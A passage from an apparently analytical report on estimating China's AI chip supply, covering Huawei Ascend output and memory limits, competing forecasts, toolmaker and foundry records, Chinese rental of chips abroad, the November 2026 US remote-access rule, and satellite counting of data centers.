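|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 70% | 4.5 million | 336,000 | 394,000 | 336,000 |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 6 million | 576,000 | 600,000 | 576,000 |
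| Better die yield only | 40% | 80% | 6 million | 768,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| High | 40% | 90% | 8 million | 864,000 | 900,000 | 864,000 |

The high case has more than two and a half times the output of the low case, from the same number of wafers. In the middle case, raising only the die yield adds just 24,000 chips, because the memory supply runs out.

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's leftover memory is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Epoch starts from the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls, and assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including stacks lost in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. If Huawei had instead received 70% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000.

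Estimates of annual output also depend on how long production takes and how quickly it grows. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in June becomes a chip the following February. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

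### Competing estimates for 2025 and 2026

American officials have given very different numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later, the administration reportedly approved H200 sales partly because it expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted that figure in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked for the evidence behind it. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C in large numbers without foreign parts.

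The officials may have been counting different things. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every die its suppliers could produce. "A few million" would be a reasonable estimate of how many chips the factories could make dies for, but a poor estimate of how many finished chips Huawei could sell.

Analysts outside government also disagreed about how many AI chips China made in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumed 400,000 Ascends and tested 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case, calling it double the highest public estimate. But three months earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had put the year's shipments at 805,000. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That is close to the firm's forecast for 2026, so McGuire may have mixed up the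 years.

Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to people cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That number includes dies Huawei already had in stock. At two dies per chip, that is enough for at most 800,000 chips.

IFP expects Huawei to produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) compared this estimate with IFP's figure of 6.89 million for the United States.

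| Source | Year | Estimate for Huawei | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 chips | Not explained |
| McGuire | 2025 | 400,000 chips; 800,000 in the high case | Top of the public estimates he knew of, then double |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 chips | Dies from both TSMC and SMIC; HBM is the limit |
| White House officials | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs | Not explained |
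| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | Only Chinese HBM, no smuggling |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million chips; 2 million in the high case | Continued growth |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Adds up each source of memory |
| IFP | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | Weighted by performance |

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 is a fifth of Epoch AI's, although the two nearly agree about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI thinks there was enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 chips. Its forecast also includes 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled or previously smuggled memory, 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory, and 750,000 of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM at all.

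Patel and colleagues had considered slower kinds of memory and judged them unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, where memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues seem to have been right about the shortage, but they don't seem to have expected Huawei to design around it on such a scale.

Epoch AI's estimate also has weak points. Epoch AI infers the 950PR's memory type partly from a purported photograph, in which the modules sit too far from the dies to be HBM. The 750,000 figure is a sales plan that Tom's Hardware reported, so the estimate depends partly on what Huawei hoped to sell. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly speculative".

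Still, IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators for the first half of 2026 is about twice the low forecast for the whole year, and is compatible with 1.5 million for the year if production sped up in the second half. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports Huawei's admission in September that it could not keep up with demand.

Huawei also makes only part of China's AI chips. The chip designer Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware points out that it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces. If that share is right, other companies would add roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000.

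### Chip counts and computing power

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but with less than 4% of the total computing power. Nvidia's projected 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100-equivalents, or nearly four per chip, while Huawei's 1.5 million equal 880,000, or about 0.6 per chip.

The average speed of Huawei's chips has also become harder to estimate, because its newer chip is slower. On paper, the 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, and the 950 about half of one. The 572,000 accelerators that IDC counted would equal about 458,000 H100s if they were all 910Cs, but only about 290,000 if they were all 950s. An analyst who only counted chips could mistake a switch to smaller, weaker dies for a jump in computing power.

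IFP's numbers look much smaller than the others because the B300 is so fast. By Epoch AI's figures, it performs 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 2 quadrillion for the Ascend 950, so one B300 equals almost seven Ascends. If IFP compares the chips in the same way, its range corresponds to between 420,000 and 1.1 million Ascend 950s, which overlaps with several of the chip counts. Epoch AI's count of 1.5 million would still be higher.

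Two estimates that count the same chips can still differ if they use different measures. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Nvidia about 200 times ahead of Huawei in arithmetic in 2026, but 71 times ahead in bandwidth. Software also affects the comparison. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100 in practice, well below its rated performance.

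Comparing whole systems can also mislead. White House officials reportedly concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The Huawei system contains 384 chips and the Nvidia system 72, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much compute China can produce. The officials would have needed to know how many CloudMatrix systems Huawei could build.

The disagreements matter less than they seem to for judging the American lead, because even McGuire's high case puts Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, and Epoch AI's upper bound is 6%. But a twofold error in the absolute number is serious for someone trying to work out how many models Chinese companies can train, or whether smuggled chips still matter to them.

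### What toolmakers and memory suppliers can see

Western suppliers can check some terms of the production formula. A company that sells chipmaking machines knows how many it has sold to each customer, and the number of machines limits how many wafers a factory can process. Immersion scanners, for example, print fine circuit patterns by shining ultraviolet light through a layer of water. If a factory has ten scanners that can each make 100,000 exposures a month, and a 7-nanometer wafer needs 30 exposures, the factory can produce at most about 33,000 wafers a month. Machine sales also give early warning of new capacity, because a factory installs its machines before it makes chips.

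Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, up 27% from 2023, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. Someone who followed only SMIC would have missed that Huawei was becoming a large chip manufacturer.

That figure is an analyst's estimate. Toolmakers generally publish much vaguer information, such as the share of their sales that goes to China. The Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its chief executive said that new Chinese factories would support demand in 2027 and beyond. An outsider can tell from this that China is still expanding its chip production, but not how much of the new capacity will go to AI.

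Sales by Besi, a smaller Dutch supplier, may give a more specific clue. Huawei plans to stack dies to make up for SMIC's older technology, and Besi is the leading maker of machines for one way of bonding them. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first six months of 2025 and 45% in the last three, though Epoch AI considers this a noisy signal. EV Group's machines matter even more for Huawei's plan, but the company is private and doesn't publish its accounts.

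Sales figures can also mislead because Chinese companies stockpile tools. Patel and colleagues say CXMT bought years' worth in 2024 because it expected sanctions. Sales figures don't distinguish tools that are making chips from tools that haven't been installed.

An engineer who installs and repairs scanners in a Chinese factory can see which machines are running, how hard the factory works them and how often parts wear out. Toolmakers don't publish these observations, so it is hard to know how much they have shared with governments. American companies lost much of this access to advanced factories in October 2022, when the US government restricted what their staff could do there. The same visits can also help Chinese chipmakers improve. Patel and colleagues say that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT individual manufacturing steps.

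Memory suppliers knew the most about Huawei's main bottleneck, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, and shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the US controls and the compliance deadline. At eight stacks per 910C, Samsung's shipments held enough memory for 1.4 million chips, before packaging losses. Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei, so it would have known more about how much memory it sold than about who ended up using it.

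After the ban, analysts instead used the accounts of two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. Both publish their revenue every month, and analysts attribute sudden increases in it to sales of restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI assumes that revenue above the normal level came from smuggled memory, and estimates the quantity by dividing that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, an extra $15 million would be a million gigabytes, enough for about 7,800 910Cs before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis exposed the trade in 2025, and Patel and colleagues say the revenue then returned to normal. They believe the scheme stopped, but if the smugglers moved to companies that publish less, the estimate would now miss their sales.

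### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC's order books contained the best information about early Ascend production, but the orders were in the name of Sophgo, an intermediary. Huawei ordered through Sophgo because US rules barred it from using TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers this way. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. At about 80 dies per wafer, that would have required at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and when, but apparently not that they were for Huawei.

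A teardown helped expose the arrangement. In a teardown, analysts open a chip's package, photograph the die under a microscope and compare its markings and structures with those of known manufacturers. After investigators identified a TSMC die that had reached Huawei, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Particle News. Huawei had presented its 910C chip as a rival to Nvidia's. In October 2025 the research firm TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies in the 910C as well, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which means the chip's most important parts were foreign.

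After the discovery, Huawei's shipments could no longer be taken as a measure of China's own chip production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older 910B, which uses one die. In 2025 it shipped 653,000 910Cs and about 150,000 others. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs and a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, the two years' output would have needed about 2.5 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC.

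Patel and colleagues believe SMIC was making large numbers of Ascend dies by 2025, while McGuire suspects it may have made few or none of the 910 series. Shipment figures would look the same whoever made the dies, but researchers could settle the question by taking apart many chips from different months, since each die carries evidence of who made it.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro had surprised outsiders in the opposite direction in 2023, when a TechInsights teardown showed that SMIC had made the phone's 7-nanometer processor. Better sales records would not necessarily have prevented the surprise, because many outsiders had misjudged what SMIC's engineers could do with machines that Western companies had sold them. Patel and colleagues note that an ASML scanner that Chinese factories could legally buy is capable of making 7-nanometer chips.

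The phone was also weak evidence about AI chip production. Phone processors are small enough that most dies work even on an immature production line, but the same rate of defects per area could ruin four out of five of the larger Ascend dies. The teardown proved that SMIC could make 7-nanometer circuits, but analysts still needed yield figures to know whether it could make large AI chips in quantity.

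Foundries may still be making chips for Chinese companies without knowing it. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned of a loophole in the rule that requires foundries to check their customers, quoting a report that "an unknown number of high-end semiconductors" might be reaching Beijing. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the rule BIS announced in November restored restrictions on Chinese shell companies using TSMC and Samsung. If foundries now turn such orders away, fewer dies will be missing from estimates of Chinese supply, but investigators will also have no foreign order records to examine later.

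### If tool sales and servicing ended

Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would ban all sales of ASML's immersion scanners to China. It would also restrict support for equipment already there and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch government opposes it. McGuire expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that it may be delayed until 2027.

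At first, a complete ban could make one part of the estimate easier. If no more Western scanners reached China, toolmakers' past sales records would give a reasonably firm upper limit on how much the scanners already there could produce.

The estimate would get worse as the machines aged. Without service visits, outsiders wouldn't know how many still worked, or whether factories were stripping some for parts. A scanner that runs 60% of the time produces a third less than one that runs 90%, and an analyst who didn't know which was true would have to allow for both. Toolmakers would also stop hearing about new factories from customers planning their orders. Governments that license the sales would stop receiving applications, and investors would lose most of the information they now get from ASML's China revenue.

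Chinese-made tools would gradually make the old records less useful, because Western suppliers don't see the orders that factories place with Chinese toolmakers. ASML's chief financial officer has said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese companies are already trying to build competing tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion, and another company, Naura, unveiled a machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026.

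Some evidence would remain available. Many of the machines for stacking and packaging chips are outside current US controls, so Besi could keep reporting its Chinese sales. Analysts could also keep taking Ascend chips apart. They need only a few to learn the die size, manufacturer and memory type, but they would need other sources for the number of wafers and the yield.

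## Chinese use of rented chips abroad

Chinese developers can train models on chips rented abroad, which even a perfect count of the chips inside China would miss. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

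### How a rental works

A company in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan buys servers with Nvidia chips and installs them in a data center. A Chinese developer rents some of the servers, and in Southeast Asia the contracts often last five to seven years. The developer's engineers log in from China, upload their code and training data, run the job and download the finished model.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally, but buying them required a license. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell such chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery elsewhere, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy a Blackwell chip without a license,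 but it could rent one from a Malaysian company. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A company that rents out chips can learn much more about their use than a company that sells them:

| What the provider can learn | How | What can mislead it |
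|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Contract, payments, login addresses | Shell companies; private networks that hide where a login comes from |
| How many chips the customer uses, and which type | The provider has to reserve them | The customer may rent more chips elsewhere |
| How many hours the chips run | Usage meters | A customer on a long contract may leave chips idle |
| What the chips are computing | Monitoring software, network traffic, power use | The customer may control the software; providers generally say they don't look |

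A provider can calculate how much computing a customer used by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran. If DeepSeek had rented the chips for its V3 model, the provider would have known the total of 2,788,000 chip-hours before DeepSeek published it. Working out what the computing was for is harder. A provider that rents out whole servers may not see the customer's programs, but it can measure electricity use and network traffic. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls during the day as people use it.

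### The contracts that have become public

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. The next month, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

A B200 does about 2.25 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so INF Tech's chips are equivalent to roughly 5,200 H100s and Tencent's to roughly 34,000. Tan argues that INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That may be right for the frontier of 2026, but if INF Tech's chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, they could repeat V3's final training run in about three weeks.

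There is less public information about the larger users. Alibaba and ByteDance don't publish how many chips they rent in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis has identified ByteDance as the largest customer of Oracle, an American cloud company.

A contract's price is a poor guide to the number of chips it covers. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal works out at $80,000 per chip, but an analyst who knew only the total price would have to guess the hourly rate and the length of the contract to estimate the number of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.2 billion would pay for about 23,000 chips for three years or 14,000 for five.

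The US government has also had trouble finding out who uses chips abroad. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. Investigators had to use Nvidia's records and site visits to work out what Megaspeed's customer accounts might have shown them.

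### Estimates of the total

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the total, between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

King gets the upper bound by starting with all the AI chips that American companies have sold or built for themselves, as counted by Epoch AI, and removing those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

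| Step | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove chips that cloud companies have set aside for US frontier labs | 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | 9 million |

The 9 million measures the compute for rent to anyone, so Chinese companies could use all of it only if no one elsewhere rented any. The figure may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their compute, and King's subtractions may have missed some of the chips they keep for their own products.

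King bases the lower bound on journalists' reports of what Chinese companies rent. The INF Tech and Tencent contracts make up only about 6% of the 670,000, so most of it must come from larger and less precisely documented arrangements. Such a count leaves out deals that reporters haven't discovered, but it can also be too high because some reports describe data centers that are still under construction.

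The range is wide because neither bound is based on records of how much cloud providers rent to Chinese companies. As far as King knows, providers don't share those figures with the public or the US government, if they track them at all. The lower bound is about 7% of the upper one. If China's share of the rental market were five percentage points higher, at 12%, the total would rise by 450,000 H100-equivalents. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. That is a reasonable reading of the reports, but they can't be used to estimate how much has gone unreported.

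King also cites an estimate of about 1 million from analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, producing a spread of results. The method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but it adds no information about unreported contracts. ChinaTalk's figure is 50% higher than King's lower bound but still near the bottom of King's range. The two estimates probably relied on many of the same news reports, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

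According to King, the million rented H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates would increase the compute available to China by at least 80%, and even 670,000 would increase it by more than 60%. These percentages imply that China already owns a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that it owned about 2 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, in which case renting 670,000 would add only about a third.

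Analysts can also estimate rentals from demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had procured by any means. A day later, Nick Corvino's companion article for ChinaTalk estimated that the country would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train its models and serve their users. The two results were nearly identical, although the authors had not shared their figures beforehand.

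In principle, an analyst can estimate how much compute China rents by subtracting the chips it owns from the compute it needs. Corvino's demand estimate of 2.8 million minus Epoch AI's ownership estimate of 2 million leaves 800,000, which is between King's lower bound and ChinaTalk's simulation. But if Corvino's figure were 10% too high, the result would fall to 520,000, and if it were 10% too low, it would rise to 1.08 million. Corvino admits that the demand estimate involves a good deal of "vibes-based guessing", so an error of 10% would be small.

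### Whether rentals give American agencies a window

Tan suggests that Washington may have left rentals alone for so long because they could be a source of intelligence. A developer that trains on someone else's machines exposes its work to the owner, and American intelligence agencies may be able to get information from the owner. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main US law on collecting foreign intelligence, lets the government obtain information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. The law could cover a Chinese developer that rents from an American provider.

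If agencies used this access fully, they could learn things that no chip seller knows. Billing records would show how much compute a developer was using and whether it had started a large training run. Files on the provider's machines might include the training code or the model itself, months before its release.

There are reasons to doubt that they learn this much. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. Tan points out that they are technically able to, but a provider can't hand over workload records it doesn't keep. An agency would have to ask for monitoring in advance and know which customer to watch.

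Chinese companies also seem to avoid renting chips where they would be easiest to watch. They could legally have rented them in the United States, but the known contracts are mostly in Southeast Asia and Japan. Tan thinks the most likely reason is that the US government has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence within its own borders. If so, the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to use American data centers. But price and available capacity could also explain the choice, and information about Chinese rentals in the United States is scarce.

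Many of the providers aren't American either. The law gives Washington no comparable way to demand records from the Japanese company that serves Tencent. Oracle's business with ByteDance supports Tan's argument better, because an American company holds the accounts even if the chips are in Southeast Asia. American agencies may have other ways to get into a foreign provider's systems, but those would not depend on keeping the rentals legal.

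Nobody outside government can judge how valuable the intelligence has been. Tan calls it an open question and urges Congress to investigate it before banning rentals. Washington's long inaction is weak evidence that the intelligence was useful, because the inaction may have had other causes. Tan also mentions the wish to protect American cloud companies' market share and to keep a threat in reserve, and BIS may not have considered remote access an urgent danger.

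To keep this source of information, Washington has to let Chinese developers train on Blackwell chips that it refuses to sell them. Intelligence alone would justify that only if agencies were learning something they could not learn more easily in another way, such as by testing the models after release. Forecasters and companies are unlikely to hear what the agencies learn.

### Proposals to make cloud companies report

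Know-your-customer rules would give the government some of the same information openly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when a customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The cloud companies would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers.

Officials would have learned about some training runs from the reports while the runs were still going on. The plan would not have covered a Malaysian or Japanese company that bought its own Nvidia servers, so it would probably have missed both INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals. The training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

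Another approach made information a condition of getting chips. In October 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers, letting approved ones receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an approved center might have to admit American inspectors, and BIS could bar it from supplying countries of concern with computing power above set limits. Exporters also had to get the center to certify how it would use the chips.

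The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 similarly required the buyer in certain sales to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside 18 approved countries, even by renting out access to them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. For shipments equivalent to more than about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have received the certificate before the chips left. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

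The Remote Access Security Act would go further by defining remote access to compute as an export. BIS could then require licenses for cloud services, including those from data centers inside the United States, and penalize companies that broke the rules. Providers would have to check who their customers and end users were. The House passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, which had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November 2026.

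Identity checks depend on reliable documents, and Tan warns that a developer can rent through anonymous shell companies, hide its location and divide a training run among several data centers. Checking every cloud customer thoroughly would be expensive, so Tan proposes starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing customers whose compute use passes a threshold.

### The terms of the November 2026 rule

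The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips in a data center, which lets BIS restrict rentals without redefining cloud services as exports. The license requirement covers data centers that serve companies from China, Macau, or countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides on applications case by case.

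The requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 340 B200s. INF Tech's contract is almost seven times the threshold, and Tencent's is more than 40 times. With about 760 H100s, a developer as efficient as DeepSeek would need about five months to repeat V3's final training run.

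Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centers, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply for a license. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions".

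A second part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips especially likely to be diverted. The requirement applies whoever the final customer is, but buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions to BIS. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the reports are monthly. The exemption doesn't apply to the first part of the rule, so an exporter that knows an American company's data center in Malaysia will serve ByteDance above the threshold still needs a license.

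Data centers and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies in the listed countries. The rule effectively puts a know-your-customer duty on foreign providers, whom the 2024 proposal would not have covered.

### Information the rule creates and destroys

BIS will probably know more about rentals in early 2027 than ever before. Every large provider that wants to keep its Chinese customers legally must apply by February, and a useful application would have to identify those customers and their compute use. If most providers applied, BIS could replace King's thirteenfold range with something close to a count. The monthly reports and the licenses for five countries would also show where new chips were going.

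A provider that decides to drop its Chinese customers has no reason to apply, so its past contracts could remain unknown. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies are significant but contestable. Other operators may hesitate to describe old contracts to BIS because they fear punishment.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees, creates another gap. ByteDance can use the same kinds of chips to recommend videos and to train language models, so a provider has to know what the customer is running to tell whether the exemption applies. The rule therefore encourages careful providers to start asking and dishonest customers to describe a training run as a recommender system.

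The public will probably lose information right away. King's estimate depends on news reports, press releases and earnings calls. Companies could discuss these contracts fairly openly because they were legal. A provider that now needs a license, or hopes to avoid needing one, has less reason to announce a Chinese customer, and BIS doesn't normally publish license applications.

BIS's own advantage could also fade. If it refuses most applications, providers will stop sending them. Some Chinese developers may then spread their work over small, unlinked data centers. Ten such centers, each just under the threshold, could supply about 7,600 H100-equivalents without a license under the first part of the rule. That is more than INF Tech rents, though slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across them. Tan adds that the cost of checking customers may push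 some foreign data centers toward Chinese chips, whose use American exporters could not report. A shortage of Chinese chips for export limits this shift for now.

Chinese developers can still rent chips in data centers inside the United States, because selling chips from one company to another within the country is not an export. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese developers to consider renting in the United States. American agencies can monitor machines there more easily than anywhere else. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS block those rentals as well.

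## Finding Chinese data centers from satellite images and public records

Outsiders can also count AI chips by finding the data centers that house them. This doesn't require help from the chips' seller or the data center's owner, so it would still work if trade ended completely. But analysts rely on sales figures to work out which chips a data center contains.

### How analysts find a data center

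Epoch AI runs a public tracker of large AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a search usually begins with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post that gives a rough location. Analysts scan the area in free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which are too blurry to show equipment but taken often enough to reveal newly cleared land. They then buy sharper commercial images, in which a pixel may be 30 centimeters wide or less.

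A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, so analysts look for three kinds of equipment. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators stand in a row beside the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, but in China it is often housed in a plain rectangular building that leaves only the cables visible.

Construction gives early warning of a new data center. Huawei is building one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, so anyone watching the site from the start had 20 months' notice.

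### From cooling units to a chip count

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. The calculation has two steps:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*chips = IT power ÷ (watts per chip × server overhead)*

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that each AI chip needs. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for non-Nvidia chips.

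Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that the four Horinger buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts. Epoch AI reduced this to 216 megawatts because only about 76% of the server racks in the area are reportedly in use. Excluding one building that had not started running leaves 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's totals imply that each of Huawei's Ascend chips draws about 860 watts, or 1,500 with overhead, so 170 megawatts would power about 113,000 chips. Most are 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and together the chips equal about 81,000 H100s.

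Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. Cooling is one source of error, because a unit's capacity can be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. But it tuned the model on some of the data centers it uses to measure the error, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar sites. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

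American sites are easier to check than Chinese ones. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some were based on the substations, gas turbines and direct reports. US data centers also usually need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the number and capacity of the generators. Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese sites depend more heavily on the cooling equipment.

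### What the images leave open

An image of a data center's roof doesn't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts the IT power of an Alibaba data center in Hebei province at 169 megawatts, almost the same as Horinger's. But it estimates only 32,000 H100-equivalents there, because it assumes Alibaba filled the buildings with Nvidia's H20s. The same power would support about 80,000 if the buildings held Ascends, as at Horinger, and about 200,000 if they held chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the Tennessee site that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

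To choose among such possibilities, Epoch AI looks at which chips were on sale when the building opened. For Horinger, it used its own estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after they are sold. This means the satellite estimate is not a fully independent check on the chip counts, but it can still reveal a large mistake. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and that Horinger held about 11% of them by August. If analysts found enough Ascend data centers to hold 2 million, either the sales estimate would be too low or many of the buildings would be empty or full of something else.

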